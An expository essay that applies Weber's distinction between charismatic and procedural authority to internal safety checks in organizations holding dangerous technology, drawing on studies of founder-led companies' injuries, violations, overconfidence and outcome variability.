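# Charismatic and Procedural Authority in Organizations That Hold Dangerous Technology

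## What are charismatic and procedural authority, and why might they matter for safety?

Charismatic authority is power that followers accept because they believe the leader has exceptional personal gifts. Procedural authority is power that people accept because it belongs to an office whose holder uses it under general rules. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) drew this distinction and called the procedural kind "legal" or "rational-legal" authority. It bears on safety in organizations that handle technology that can kill people or do damage on a large scale, such as weapons laboratories, reactor fleets, space agencies and the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Many of these organizations have internal safety checks, meaning people, bodies or rules for finding dangers, reporting them, and delaying or stopping the work. Many people suspect that charismatic leaders,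 especially founders, tolerate such checks less readily than bureaucracies do.

Suppose an engineer finds a faulty valve two days before a test and says the test has to wait, but the founder looks at the same data and says it will go ahead. If the technicians follow the founder because the founder has been right before when experts were wrong, the engineer can only try to change the founder's mind. Suppose they instead follow written rules that give the founder's office control of the budget and the engineer's office the power to halt a test. Then the founder cannot overrule a halt, and a technician who ignores the founder's order to proceed is doing the job properly. But rules can also prevent the engineer from stopping the test. If they allow a halt on only three listed grounds and a faulty valve is not one of them, the test goes ahead with all the required approvals.

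### Weber's three types of authority

Weber set out his types of authority in *Economy and Society*, which his widow, Marianne Weber, published in 1921 and 1922 (Sager and Rosser, 2021, *Weberian Bureaucracy*). He began by separating power from authority. Power is the chance that a person will get their way despite resistance, on whatever basis. Authority is the narrower chance that a given group will obey a given command, and it requires at least some willingness to obey. Wages, habit and affection all help to produce obedience, but Weber (1922) held in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (the English title of the book's first part) that no ruler relies on these alone. Rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command, and Weber classified authority by the content of that belief.

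Under legal authority, people believe that enacted rules are legal and that those the rules put in charge have the right to give orders. They owe obedience to the rules, and to a person only within the scope of that person's office. Under traditional authority, people believe in the sanctity of old custom and obey whoever custom places in command, who is also bound by it. Under charismatic authority, people are devoted to the holiness, heroism or exemplary character of one individual and obey that individual out of personal trust.

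Weber classified authority by why people believe it is legitimate, rather than by the number of rulers or the size of the group, because he thought this belief shaped the kind of obedience, the kind of staff the chief employs and the way the chief uses power. If he was right, a safety department, as part of that staff, will work differently under a charismatic chief than under a legal one, even if the two organization charts are identical.

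The three are "ideal types", concepts that Weber deliberately sharpened so that he could compare real cases against them. He did not expect to find them in pure form, and Schnepel's *Max Weber's Theory of Charisma and Its Applicability to Anthropological Research* stresses that concrete cases normally mix them. A large company run by its founder is one such mixture. Its accountants and engineers hold offices with defined duties, but Weber observed that the top of a bureaucracy always contains something that is not purely bureaucratic, because the entrepreneur possesses the position much as a monarch possesses a throne. He also wrote that the entrepreneur was the only type in modern society to have kept some immunity from the control of bureaucratic experts. Weber was describing business in general, but this immunity matters more in a company whose experts know how its technology could cause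 a disaster.

### How people obey a charismatic leader

The word "charisma" comes from the vocabulary of early Christianity and means "gift of grace". Weber defined it as a quality for which others set a person apart and treat them as having supernatural, superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Because this definition depends on how followers see the leader, Weber counted Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. Likewise, an observer can establish that a technology company's staff treat the founder as uniquely gifted without deciding whether they are right.

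Followers give this recognition freely but also feel it as a duty, a tension Schnepel points out. Leaders treat it as a duty too. Weber wrote that every king or war leader of this type has regarded people who resisted or ignored him as delinquent. When two people claim charismatic backing for opposite commands, only one can be right, and the loser has committed a wrong he must atone for. This leaves little room for a loyal opponent who shares the mission but thinks the leader is mistaken about a particular test.

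The leader must also keep proving the gift. If the leader goes too long without success, and above all if the followers stop benefiting, the authority is likely to disappear. Weber's example is the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance after droughts and floods as well as after defeats in war. This need for proof could help or harm safety. A disaster can destroy a charismatic leader, which gives the leader a reason to avoid one. But the proof has to be something followers can see, such as a launch, a dive or a product that nobody thought possible, and they can't see an accident that a careful engineer prevented. A leader who accepts a long delay for safety gives up proof now for a benefit that followers may never notice.

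A charismatic leader's staff are disciples who, Weber wrote, have no appointment, career, promotion or salary in the ordinary sense, and no fixed area of responsibility. The leader calls them to the work because of qualities the leader sees in them, and steps in personally whenever they seem unable to do a task. General rules do not bind the leader, who decides each case afresh. Weber summed up this attitude in a line adapted from the Gospels: "It is written … but I say unto you …". In his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Talcott Parsons concludes that a disciple can have no established rights in the position, particularly against the leader. This consequence matters most for safety because a safety officer needs such rights.

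Later writers have often treated charisma as a set of personal traits, such as a gift for speaking. Barisione (2023), in *Reviving Metapersonal Charisma in Max Weber*, calls this reading simplistic and blames its persistence on leadership studies, among other fields. Scoring a chief executive's speeches for vision and confidence, for example, measures style but doesn't show whether staff obey because of it.

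### The office, the rule and the file

Procedural authority works through offices. In Weber's account, each office has defined duties, the powers needed to carry them out, and conditions on the use of those powers. Offices form a hierarchy, in which each lower office answers to a higher one and can appeal to it. Officials qualify through technical training and receive a fixed salary. They do not own their equipment or their posts. They put decisions in writing, including preliminary proposals, and the files remain after their writers leave. Sager and Rosser summarize the model as a body of public servants who are hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined.

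Several of these features would help an engineer with bad news. Because each official's competence is defined, everyone knows that valves are the engineer's business. The right of appeal lets the engineer take the matter higher after a first refusal. A written objection makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody knew. Weber thought bureaucracy was more precise, stable and reliable than any other form of administration, and he attributed its strength to knowledge. He wrote that, over the long run, the trained permanent official usually gets his way against a nominally superior cabinet minister who is not a specialist.

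Even so, a bureaucracy is not automatically a safety check. Weber's official is under strict discipline, and promotion depends on the judgment of superiors, who may be the people whose schedule a safety complaint would upset. Hierarchies also differ in how far up a complaint can travel and whether anyone must rule on it. Official secrecy, which Weber regarded as typical of bureaucracies and traced to a striving for power, can keep knowledge of a hazard inside one department.

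Procedural authority can also turn back into personal authority. Parsons says that officeholders tend to claim obedience as individuals and that subordinates tend to grant it, so staff come to obey John Jones because of his prestige when they owe obedience only to his post. He thought the separation between person and office was subtle and hard to maintain. A company can therefore have a full set of safety rules while its staff still follow one person because of that person's prestige.

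### How charisma turns into offices

Weber called the change from personal authority to a lasting structure the "routinization" of charisma. He thought charismatic authority exists in its pure form only while it is emerging, and then becomes tradition, rules or a blend of the two.

The pressure comes largely from the followers and, even more strongly, from the staff. A few enthusiasts will live on gifts and devotion. Most people eventually want an income, a family life and a secure position, and they want the community to continue. They therefore have an interest in putting their own status on a footing that does not depend on the leader's mood. The pressure becomes obvious when the leader dies or leaves, because somebody has to decide who commands next. Weber listed six ways of settling the succession:

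- Followers search for a new leader who shows certain signs, as in the search for a new Dalai Lama.
- They consult an oracle, draw lots or use some other technique of revelation.
- The leader names a successor, and the followers recognize the choice.
- The leader's staff identify the right person, and the community accepts their finding, as in the early selection of bishops.
- The followers treat charisma as hereditary and look to the leader's family.
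- A ritual, such as anointing or coronation, passes the quality from one holder to the next.

In each case the followers transfer some of their belief from a person to a sign, a method, a bloodline or a ceremony. Ceremony goes furthest, because it can separate charisma from individuals altogether. Weber called the result the charisma of office. A Catholic priest's sacraments are valid whatever his character, because the power belongs to the office. A safety post could in principle acquire something similar, if staff came to treat its order to stop as binding regardless of who held the post or how well they were liked.

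Besides a settled succession, the change requires the staff to adopt everyday routines. They set tests and training for new members, which a true charismatic leader can reject but a successor chosen by the staff cannot. Regular income replaces irregular gifts, and missions that the leader used to assign on the spot become fixed posts. These changes cause friction. In *Economy and Society*, Weber described the conflict between the charisma of office and personal charisma as typical of many historical situations. A small modern example is a founder overruling the head of safety they appointed.

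Charismatic authority does not necessarily give way to rules. Weber thought that when a mission turned into an office, the office more often resembled a ruler's household than a bureaucracy. A founder's retirement might therefore leave behind a circle of old loyalists who guard their positions, and no independent safety office.

Some scholars doubt that routinization has to happen. The entry *Routinization* in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* gives Weber's position that charismatic authority cannot directly survive the loss of the leader, so the group must settle in some orderly way who holds power. Andrews-Lee (2021), in *A Theory of Charismatic Movement Revival*, disputes this with a theory of "personalistic revival", using the cases of Peronism in Argentina and Chavismo in Venezuela. Followers in both movements have stayed emotionally attached to the dead founder, and later leaders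 have ruled by tying themselves to the founder's memory while bypassing institutions. If companies can behave in the same way, waiting for a charismatic founder to leave is a poor way to get stronger checks.

### Evidence from SEMATECH

Weber's examples are mostly prophets and kings. In *Charisma and Its Routinization in Two Social Movement Organizations* (1986), the organizational researchers Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer made his theory usable for studying modern organizations. They compared Alcoholics Anonymous with the National Council on Alcoholism, two American bodies that each had a charismatic founder. In their account, charisma emerges only when five things come together: a person with extraordinary gifts, a crisis, a radical idea for solving it, followers who believe the person links them to something larger than themselves, and repeated successes that seem to confirm that belief.

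Their account of routinization also has five elements. An administrative apparatus develops separately from the leader and puts the program into practice. Rites and symbols transfer some of the charisma to other members. The organization works the leader's message into its written and oral traditions. It selects a successor who resembles the leader enough to keep the followers' esteem. It also continues to work toward the original mission. Much of this can begin while the leader is still in charge, which is the important point for safety because a dangerous technology can cause harm before any succession.

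The best-known business example is SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen American chip makers set up in 1987, with money from the Defense Department, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Its first chief executive was Robert Noyce, who had co-invented the integrated circuit and co-founded Fairchild Semiconductor and Intel. He held the post for the last two years of his life, until his death in 1990 (Berlin, *Entrepreneurship and the Rise of Silicon Valley*). *Transforming an industry in crisis* (Beyer and Browning, 1999) reconstructs what happened from five sources of qualitative data, including two sets of in-depth interviews, archives, direct observation and a key informant.

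They found the elements of charisma at SEMATECH. Industry leaders described their situation as a struggle for survival against an unprincipled adversary, and the remedy, cooperation among rivals, was radical for that industry. These leaders also deliberately supported Noyce's charisma. Many participants had shared memories of the industry's early days, especially at Fairchild, which made cooperation easier. The culture they built was unusually participative and democratic, and Noyce's vision outlived him because he and his colleagues had set up ways to routinize it before he died. The democratic culture fits other accounts of him. Intel's *Introducing Robert Noyce and Silicon Valley* describes him as avoiding big offices, fancy dress and an atmosphere of deference, and encouraging discussion.

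So a charismatic leader need not surround himself with silent followers, and routinization can start early. Beyond that, we can conclude little about safety from this case. SEMATECH is a single organization, and the researchers studied it partly because it was remarkable. Its main risk was commercial failure. Its member companies funded it and could withdraw, so Noyce never had the control of a founder who holds a majority of the votes. His vision survived him, but a vision can easily survive in an organization where no one could ever have stopped the leader.

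Follow-up work has not filled the gap. *How is charisma routinized?*, a doctoral dissertation, used a computer simulation to test how much of each of Trice and Beyer's ten elements was necessary, but it took its data from the same SEMATECH study, so it is not a separate test. It quotes the leadership theorists Jay Conger and Rabindra Kanungo, who said in 1998, "We know almost nothing about the routinization of charismatic leadership." The elements are also disputed. Bass (1999), in *On the taming of charisma*, objected that Beyer's critique of newer leadership research convinces only readers who accept the five components of charisma as unchangeable doctrine.

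### What a safety check needs

Weber did not write about safety departments, but his categories help to specify what one requires.

An internal check needs information about dangers such as the faulty valve, so the people who run it must see raw test results as well as summaries from the team that wants to proceed. It also needs independence, which means that those who judge the danger do not depend for pay, promotion or friendship on those who gain from going ahead. It needs the power to stop the work, because a manager can ignore an adviser. Finally, the check has to survive the use of that power. If a safety officer loses the job a month after halting a launch, that officer cannot halt another, and successors learn that they risk their jobs by doing the same. The officer's authority needs protection too, since a leader can keep the officer and quietly rewrite that authority.

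All four must hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the check would work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, because one person who controls hiring, budgets and access to data can weaken every part of the check together.

Each type of authority tends to weaken a different part of how an organization handles warnings. A charismatic leader may hear about a problem very quickly because admirers bring news directly to them, but nobody may be independent enough to press an objection after the leader has answered it. In a bureaucracy, the safety office may have tenure and written powers, but a warning may never reach it because it goes no further than a monthly report three levels below.

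### Founders, charisma, votes and office

Arguments about "founders" often run together four things that can come apart.

Being a founder is a permanent historical fact that gives a person knowledge and standing but no legal power. Charisma depends on what followers believe, and a leader who founded nothing can have it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and Hyman Rickover, who ran the US nuclear navy, both inspired exceptional loyalty without owning any part of the organizations they led. Holding the votes means being able to choose the board, whether through ordinary shares, a class of shares with extra votes, or reserved board seats. Formal office is a post such as chief executive or chair, with the powers the company's rules give it.

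Apple in 1985 shows how much the difference can matter. Steve Jobs was a co-founder, chairman of the board and exceptionally charismatic, but he lacked a majority of the votes. When he fell out with John Sculley, the chief executive, the directors sided with Sculley and Jobs lost his operating role. By contrast, Larry Page and Sergey Brin gave up their executive offices at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in December 2019 but kept a majority of the votes between them.

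The two kinds of authority call for different remedies. If founders override safety staff because their voting shares protect them from dismissal, a founder with the same shares but no devoted staff would do the same, and redrafting the company's charter could fix much of the problem. If the cause is the staff's devotion, a new charter may change little, because employees will not want to use the powers it gives them.

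### The case that charismatic founders resist checks

Part of the case that the type of authority might matter for safety follows from Weber. A charismatic leader claims the right to command on the basis of a personal mission, and a rule that binds the leader implies that something ranks above that mission. A founder may therefore see a safety rule as a stranger's veto over their life's work, while a hired manager, whose authority is already defined by limits, sees it as one more limit.

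The type of authority also affects how staff interpret dissent. When staff obey an office, they treat an engineer's objection to a valve as a technical disagreement. When they are devoted to a leader, they see the same objection as a lack of faith, and colleagues may punish the engineer before the leader hears of it. This can happen even if the leader is not a tyrant. Admirers may simply stop reporting bad news, which leaves the people who are supposed to check the leader's decisions without the information they need, even though no one has tried to undermine them.

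The sociologist Stephen Turner proposes a more specific mechanism for this argument. In *Charisma and Obedience* (1993), he describes a charismatic leader as someone who offers a new vision of risks and opportunities and shows by personal conduct that it can be realized. His extended example is the airline executive Frank Lorenzo. He develops the idea in *Charisma Reconsidered* (2003), where the leader succeeds at something that people thought too dangerous, and they revise their estimate of the danger. On this account, followers are being fairly reasonable, because they have seen the experts fail and the leader succeed.

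But success is better evidence about some risks than others. It becomes clear within a year or so whether customers will buy a strange new product, but a short run of successes reveals little about the risk of rare accidents. An operation that fails once in 50 attempts will get through its first ten without a failure about 82% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 attempts will do so about 99% of the time. Ten clean runs therefore favor the safer estimate by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, yet everyone present sees them as further proof that the leader was right and the engineers were timid. The founder may draw the same conclusion, and researchers have measured more overconfidence among founders than among hired executives.

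A charismatic leader's following can extend beyond employees. Fanelli and Misangyi's *Bringing Out Charisma* (2006) sets out a theory of how a chief executive's charisma affects external stakeholders and the intermediaries who influence them. If the theory is right, a board that overrules such a leader must reckon with admiring investors and analysts as well as staff. An outside attack may even strengthen the leader's authority. Wieser, Luedicke and Hemetsberger used Turner's idea to follow Heini Staudinger, the founder and chief executive of the Austrian shoe brand Waldviertler, through four and a half years of crisis, during which he fought Austria's financial regulator over loans he had taken from friends and customers. They conclude that the leader, his followers and his critics built his authority together. The dispute was about lending rules and put nobody's life at risk, but it shows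 how someone whose job is to say no to a leader can end up adding to that leader's appeal.

### The case that bureaucracies are worse

Safety usually requires money and time, and a leader needs enough job security to commit them. A hired chief executive who postpones a product by six months may face angry investors and a board that can appoint someone else. A founder with a majority of the votes can accept the loss. This security comes from votes more than charisma, but charisma can also help, since people who trust a leader will put up with tedious precautions that they would resent from a manager. However, a founder this secure can also refuse to take precautions, so safety depends on what the founder wants and whether that changes under pressure.

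The other half of the case is about how rules affect the people who apply them. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that a bureaucracy needs officials who behave predictably, so it trains them to follow regulations strictly and rewards them for it. Over time they become attached to the regulations themselves and lose sight of their purpose, which Merton called the displacement of goals. The same training that makes them reliable in ordinary conditions then leaves them unable to adapt when a situation arises that the rule-makers did not foresee.

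Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot who flew on Admiral Richard Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. US officials refused him citizenship because the law required five years of continuous residence and the expedition had interrupted his. The refusal injured no one, but the equivalent in a safety office would be an inspector who checks that a hazard form is complete without asking whether the hazard is acceptable. Merton's essay uses examples and reasoning to establish a mechanism, but it does not measure how often this happens.

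Large organizations also divide responsibility among many people, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When twenty people sign off on a launch, each can reasonably believe that the others have examined the part that matters, and after an accident it is hard to identify who made the decision. A founder who orders the launch in front of witnesses is at least easy to identify, which may encourage some caution.

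A popular statement of the business version of this complaint is "Founder Mode", an essay that Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, published in September 2024. It grew out of a talk by Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb. Chesky had followed the standard advice to hire good people and leave them alone, with results he called disastrous, and then found a better method by studying how Steve Jobs ran Apple. Graham argues that managers learn to tell their direct reports what to achieve without looking into how their departments work, while founders can get around this by meeting with people several levels below them. Jobs did so at an annual retreat for the hundred people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

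Graham was writing about growth, and his evidence comes from successful founders, not from those who ran their companies the same way and failed. He granted that a founder must delegate more as a company grows, and predicted that founders who cannot delegate would use "founder mode" as an excuse. His proposal has mixed effects on safety. A founder who talks directly to the engineer may learn about the valve weeks before a manager would have reported it. But employees also see from this habit that the organization chart does not bind the founder, and the safety officer's right to stop a test depends on that chart.

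### What would count as evidence

If charismatic founders resist checks more, the difference should be visible when comparing organizations with similar technology, size, money and competition. Safety staff under a charismatic founder would lose more of their disputes, and would more often be out of a job after winning one. Employees would report keeping their doubts to themselves out of loyalty or awe. The checks would grow stronger when the founder left or lost standing, even if the technology stayed the same.

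The opposing view would be stronger if there were founders who accepted delays that hired managers in the same industry refused. Bureaucratic failures would support it just as much if a warning reached an office with the power to stop the work, but the work continued because everyone had followed the procedure. If founders with a majority of the votes but no devoted following override checks as often as adored founders do, that would suggest charisma is not the cause.

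Organizations run by charismatic and procedural authority are hard to compare fairly. Founder-led companies tend to be younger and smaller than the bureaucracies they are compared with, and young companies may have understaffed safety departments whoever runs them. Accidents are also better documented than caution, since they produce public inquiries with thousands of pages of testimony, while a sensibly postponed test may leave only a changed date in a calendar. The most useful cases are therefore those in which a safety officer told a powerful leader to stop, stopping was expensive, and somebody recorded the leader's answer and what happened to the officer afterwards.

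## What do studies of founder-led companies show?

Researchers can rarely observe a safety officer telling a founder to stop, so most statistical studies count what companies must report or what regulators record, such as injuries, pollution violations, lawsuits and investigations. The results are mixed. Workers suffer more injuries under chief executives whose power comes from ownership, a group that includes founders. Yet founder-led companies commit fewer environmental violations, and they face fewer shareholder lawsuits but more secret investigations. Nearly all of these studies cover large listed American companies, and most record who founded a firm or who holds power in it but do not measure whether the staff are devoted to the leader.

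### Injuries under powerful chief executives

*Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik, 2021) used 31,924 establishment-years of data from 2002 to 2011 (an establishment-year is one workplace observed for one year). Employees had fewer injuries and illnesses, and missed fewer days of work, at firms whose chief executives had "structural" power. They also had fewer injuries and illnesses under chief executives with "expertise" power, but more under those with "ownership" power.

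These labels come from the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein, who in 1992 divided executives' power into structural, ownership, expert and prestige power. Structural power comes from formal position, as when the chief executive also chairs the board. Ownership power comes from shares and from ties to the founding of the firm. *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of 80 studies by the research institute RAND Europe for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes the ownership group as founders and owner-chief executives. The result therefore combines founders with other large owners, and founders alone might look better or worse than the group.

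Of the statistical findings, this one best fits the case for procedural authority, because power from office was associated with fewer injuries and power from ownership with more. Haga and colleagues reason that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates, and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously. They also found that structurally powerful chief executives reduced the differences in injuries between workplaces near headquarters and those farther away, as one would expect if their instructions had more effect at distant sites. It is less clear why owners should be different. They may bear more of the cost of machine guards and slower shifts, but that is a guess.

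Sean Tucker, Babatunde Ogunfowora and Dayle Ehr studied 54 organizations and 2,714 front-line workers (OHS Insider, *Study shows CEOs indirectly influence safety culture, worker injuries*). They found that chief executives mainly influence their top managers, who set an example for supervisors, who in turn influence front-line workers (ISHN, *New research links CEO behavior to workplace safety culture, injuries*). If so, a founder who takes a hazard lightly can make work less safe without giving an unsafe order, because managers will copy the attitude.

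Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that worker injuries rose when shareholders were distracted, especially in firms with weak governance. This suggests that shareholders' attention protects workers on average, even though they may press for profit. It also gives reason to doubt that companies are safer when founders have enough votes to resist shareholder pressure.

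### Pollution, lawsuits and secret investigations

*Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (Abebe and Acharya, 2022) examines major environmental violations between 2009 and 2018 at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed US firms. Founder-led companies were less likely to commit violations than companies led by hired chief executives, and committed them less often. Abebe and Acharya had expected founders to be more careful because founders feel attached to their companies and see themselves as stewards of them.

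As the companies aged, however, the relationship reversed, and founder leadership was associated with more violations. Abebe and Acharya had predicted that founders would lose their advantage over time, reasoning that companies need different things from a leader at different stages. A founder who has run a company for thirty years may also have outlasted everyone willing to object. Both explanations predict the same reversal, so the data cannot be used to tell them apart.

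Bai, Khurana and Wang (2023), in *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, studied financial conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the US, normally keeps its investigations confidential, so they used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of closed investigations. They matched these records to S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2016. The SEC investigated about 4.4% of companies in a given year. Founder-led companies were 0.8 percentage points more likely to be investigated, an increase of about 18%.

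Founder-led companies may differ from others in many ways, so Bai and colleagues also examined founders who left because of death or illness. Neither the company's conduct nor the board's judgment is likely to have caused these departures. Afterwards, the probability of an investigation fell by 18 percentage points relative to founder-led companies without such a departure. The direction of this change supports their main finding, but its size is hard to believe as a general estimate. It is more than twenty times the 0.8-point gap and four times the average rate for all companies, so the companies in this test cannot have been typical.

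The same founder-led companies looked better on most other financial measures. Their risk of securities lawsuits was 11.5% lower, they earned more profit relative to their assets, and their accounts showed fewer signs of managers adjusting earnings. They had no more SEC enforcement actions over their accounting, and no more corrections that reduced past income, than other companies did.

### How the results could all be true

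The SEC opens investigations before anyone has established wrongdoing. Bai and colleagues conclude that the agency uses investigations partly to screen companies, and that it is drawn to powerful, overconfident and risk-taking founders. Founders whom people searched for more often on Google were also more likely to be investigated, perhaps because famous people attract more tips. So a founder can keep cleaner accounts than average and still look more suspicious to a regulator. An investigation that ends without charges may mean that the founder did nothing wrong, or that the SEC could not prove wrongdoing.

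Injuries and pollution violations also have different causes. A company can injure more workers by speeding up its shifts without spilling anything, and a founder worried about the company's reputation may care more about a poisoned river, which makes the news, than about an injured warehouse worker. The studies also used different samples. Haga and colleagues counted owners as well as founders and used data ending in 2011, while Abebe and Acharya counted only founders and used data starting in 2009. Company age could explain some of the disagreement, since a sample with many old founder-led firms would make founders look worse.

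None of these outcomes directly measures resistance to internal checks. A company may have few violations because its safety staff can stop dangerous work, because its founder is careful, or because inspectors rarely visit. Only the first would show that the company's checks work.

### Overconfidence and weak management

*Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) provides more direct evidence about what founders are like by comparing the two groups at S&P 1500 companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and they more often issued earnings forecasts that turned out too high. They also handled their stock options as if they thought the market undervalued their companies. The forecasts are the strongest evidence of overconfidence because they can be checked against results, whereas optimistic language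 may be salesmanship.

Overconfidence matters for safety because an overconfident leader expects to control hazards that worry others. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites work by Chen and colleagues (2023) that links overconfident chief executives to higher injury rates. Combined with the finding on founders' overconfidence, this does not show that founders cause injuries through overconfidence. The researchers measured overconfidence in different samples, and founders may have other qualities, such as detailed knowledge of their machinery, that reduce injuries.

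Founder-led firms also tend to have weaker formal management. In *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (2016), Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun used the World Management Survey, in which trained interviewers score how well manufacturing firms monitor their operations, set targets and manage staff. Firms run by their founders had the lowest average scores of any type of ownership and leadership. The survey does not score safety departments, but a firm that does not track its output closely is unlikely to do so for its near misses. The founder of such a firm may never have built a safety check, which is a different problem from overruling one.

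A chief executive's earlier career also seems to matter for workplace safety. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that injury and illness rates were about 12.7% lower under "generalists", whose skills carry over between companies and industries, than under specialists. It attributes this partly to lighter workloads and more prudent hiring. Many founders have spent most of their careers in one company, which would place them nearer the specialists, but the study does not examine founders separately.

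### Founders and extreme results

All of these comparisons concern averages, which may be the wrong thing to compare for dangerous technology. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) based *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* on the argument that very good and very bad decisions are both more likely when one person decides than when several executives must agree, because a group has to compromise and its members' errors partly cancel out.

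They tested this on 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, using data from 1992 to 1999. They first estimated how each company's shares should have moved given how the whole market moved, then measured how far the actual returns strayed from this estimate in either direction. The typical deviation was 18.5% larger under a founder. In a second test, returns over the whole period varied about 22% more under founders. Both tests controlled for company size, age, debt, industry and the chief executive's shareholding. The founders' companies also performed better on average.

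Founder status had almost no effect on variability in industries that leave managers little discretion, such as petroleum and coal products, but it had a clear effect in industries that leave them a lot. Outside constraints such as regulation limit discretion. If the same pattern holds for safety, a founder makes the most difference where a technology is new and few outside rules apply, as with OceanGate's uncertified submersible.

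Adams and colleagues also found no relationship between variability and whether the chief executive took part in choosing directors. They suggest that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so changing who picks them may not change who really makes decisions. An independent board that sees only what the founder presents has the same weakness as a safety office that sees only summaries.

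Bai and colleagues, however, used a larger and later sample and found that founder-led companies had less volatile share prices, by 1.2% on an annualized measure. The two studies covered different companies and years and used different controls, and neither settles the matter. Share prices are also an indirect measure of safety, because they respond to products, takeovers and rumors as well as accidents.

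An invented example shows why variability would matter so much if it carried over to safety. Suppose there are two groups of 100,000 firms, and safety scores in each group follow a bell curve with an average of 100. In the "narrow" group, where executives decide together, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 10. In the "wide" group, where one person decides, it is 12, or 20% larger, which is close to the difference Adams and colleagues found in share returns.

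| Safety score | Firms in the narrow group | Firms in the wide group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 (frequent injuries) | 2,275 | 4,779 | 2.1 |
| Below 70 (a fatal accident) | 135 | 621 | 4.6 |
| Below 60 (a catastrophe) | 3 | 43 | 13.5 |

The wide group has 13.5 times as many catastrophes as the narrow group, but a researcher who compared only their averages would find no difference. The ratio is higher for worse accidents. Even if the wide group were safer on average, with a mean score of 102, it would still have about 23 catastrophes to the narrow group's 3. The wide group also has more firms with exceptionally high scores, so defenders of founders can point to real examples of outstanding care. The exact ratios assume a bell curve, which real accidents may not follow.

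The example also bears on which kind of check to choose. A committee that must agree on everything moves both careless and unusually careful leaders toward the middle, while a safety officer who can only stop work restrains only the careless ones.

### Does power amplify what a leader already wants?

These findings may mean that power lets leaders act on the attitudes they already have, so a powerful leader can make a company very safe or very dangerous, depending on how careful that leader is.

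The best evidence for this comes from a study by Michel Magnan, Yetaotao Qiu and Yu Wang, described in Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*. They tracked more than 500 chief executives of S&P 1500 companies between 2002 and 2011, and identified the US counties where each had lived between the ages of five and 15 and the natural disasters that struck those counties at the time. They treated the tenth of chief executives whose counties had suffered the most economic damage as having had an early traumatic experience, as they explain in HR Law Canada's *CEOs who experience natural disasters are more likely to lead safer workplaces* (2026). Companies led by this group reported about 24% fewer injuries per hour worked.

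Childhood disasters are a good measure because children don't choose to live through them and a company's later safety record can't cause them. The effect was strongest where the chief executive had the most power over the board. Magnan's explanation is that a weaker chief executive gives in when the board complains about the cost of safety, while a powerful one who believes in safety goes ahead with the spending. The effect was also larger where unions had less influence to protect workers and where companies were under more pressure to meet earnings targets.

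But this study shows only that power strengthens a protective attitude. It doesn't test the worry about founders, which is that power strengthens a careless one. The closest evidence for that comes from the SEC records, where Bai and colleagues found that the probability of an investigation was 1.2 percentage points higher for founders in the highest quarter for overconfidence than for those in the lowest. An investigation is a sign that regulators were suspicious, and doesn't establish that anyone was hurt.

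In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) sorted the chief executives of S&P 500 companies by whether they focus on achieving gains or on avoiding losses and harm. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, injury rates were roughly 9% higher under those who pursued gains and 16% to 18% lower under those who avoided harm. Qian and colleagues argue that leaders who pursue gains impose heavier workloads. Downgrades by stock analysts weakened the protective effect of a cautious leader, and good opportunities for growth made an ambitious leader's effect on injuries worse. A board that appoints a cautious leader therefore cannot assume that the caution will last when business conditions change.

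It is also hard to predict a leader's attitude from a biography. *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* found that chief executives who had lived through disasters without extremely bad consequences ran their companies more aggressively, while those who had seen the worst were more conservative. *Early-life disaster exposure and the investment response to monetary policy* (Adra, Gao and Menassa, 2025) found a similar pattern in how companies invest. The Concordia team's result fits this pattern, since they looked at the most damaging disasters, although they report that general risk aversion does not explain it. Hardship can also make leaders secretive. *Aftershock* links chief executives' early experience of China's Great Famine to crashes in their companies' share prices, and attributes the link to these leaders hoarding bad news.

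Even selfishness does not reliably predict harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) found fewer workplace safety failures under chief executives who scored as greedier on public and financial indicators. The rate was 9.5% lower at the upper quartile of the greed measure than at the lower quartile. The suggested reason is that greedy leaders want to avoid accidents that would damage the company's value or their own reputations.

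The main difficulty for the amplification idea is that Haga and colleagues found fewer injuries where chief executives had structural power and more where they had ownership power. If power only amplified attitudes, its average effect would depend on how many leaders were careful and how many were careless, and there would be no obvious reason for the two kinds of power to differ in this way. The idea then needs the further assumption that hired chief executives tend to favor safety more than owners do. That could be true, perhaps because a hired executive needs a clean record to get the next job, but it needs its own evidence. The studies also classify founders differently. Adams and colleagues treated founder status largely as a form of structural power, while Haga's measure groups founders with owners, so "powerful chief executives" can mean nearly opposite groups in the two studies.

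### Studies that measure charisma

Charisma depends on followers' belief, which founder status, votes, pay and Google searches don't measure. Finkelstein's prestige power comes closest among the standard measures, but he based it on things like elite education and seats on other companies' boards. Those show a leader's standing with other elites and give little evidence of what the leader's own engineers believe.

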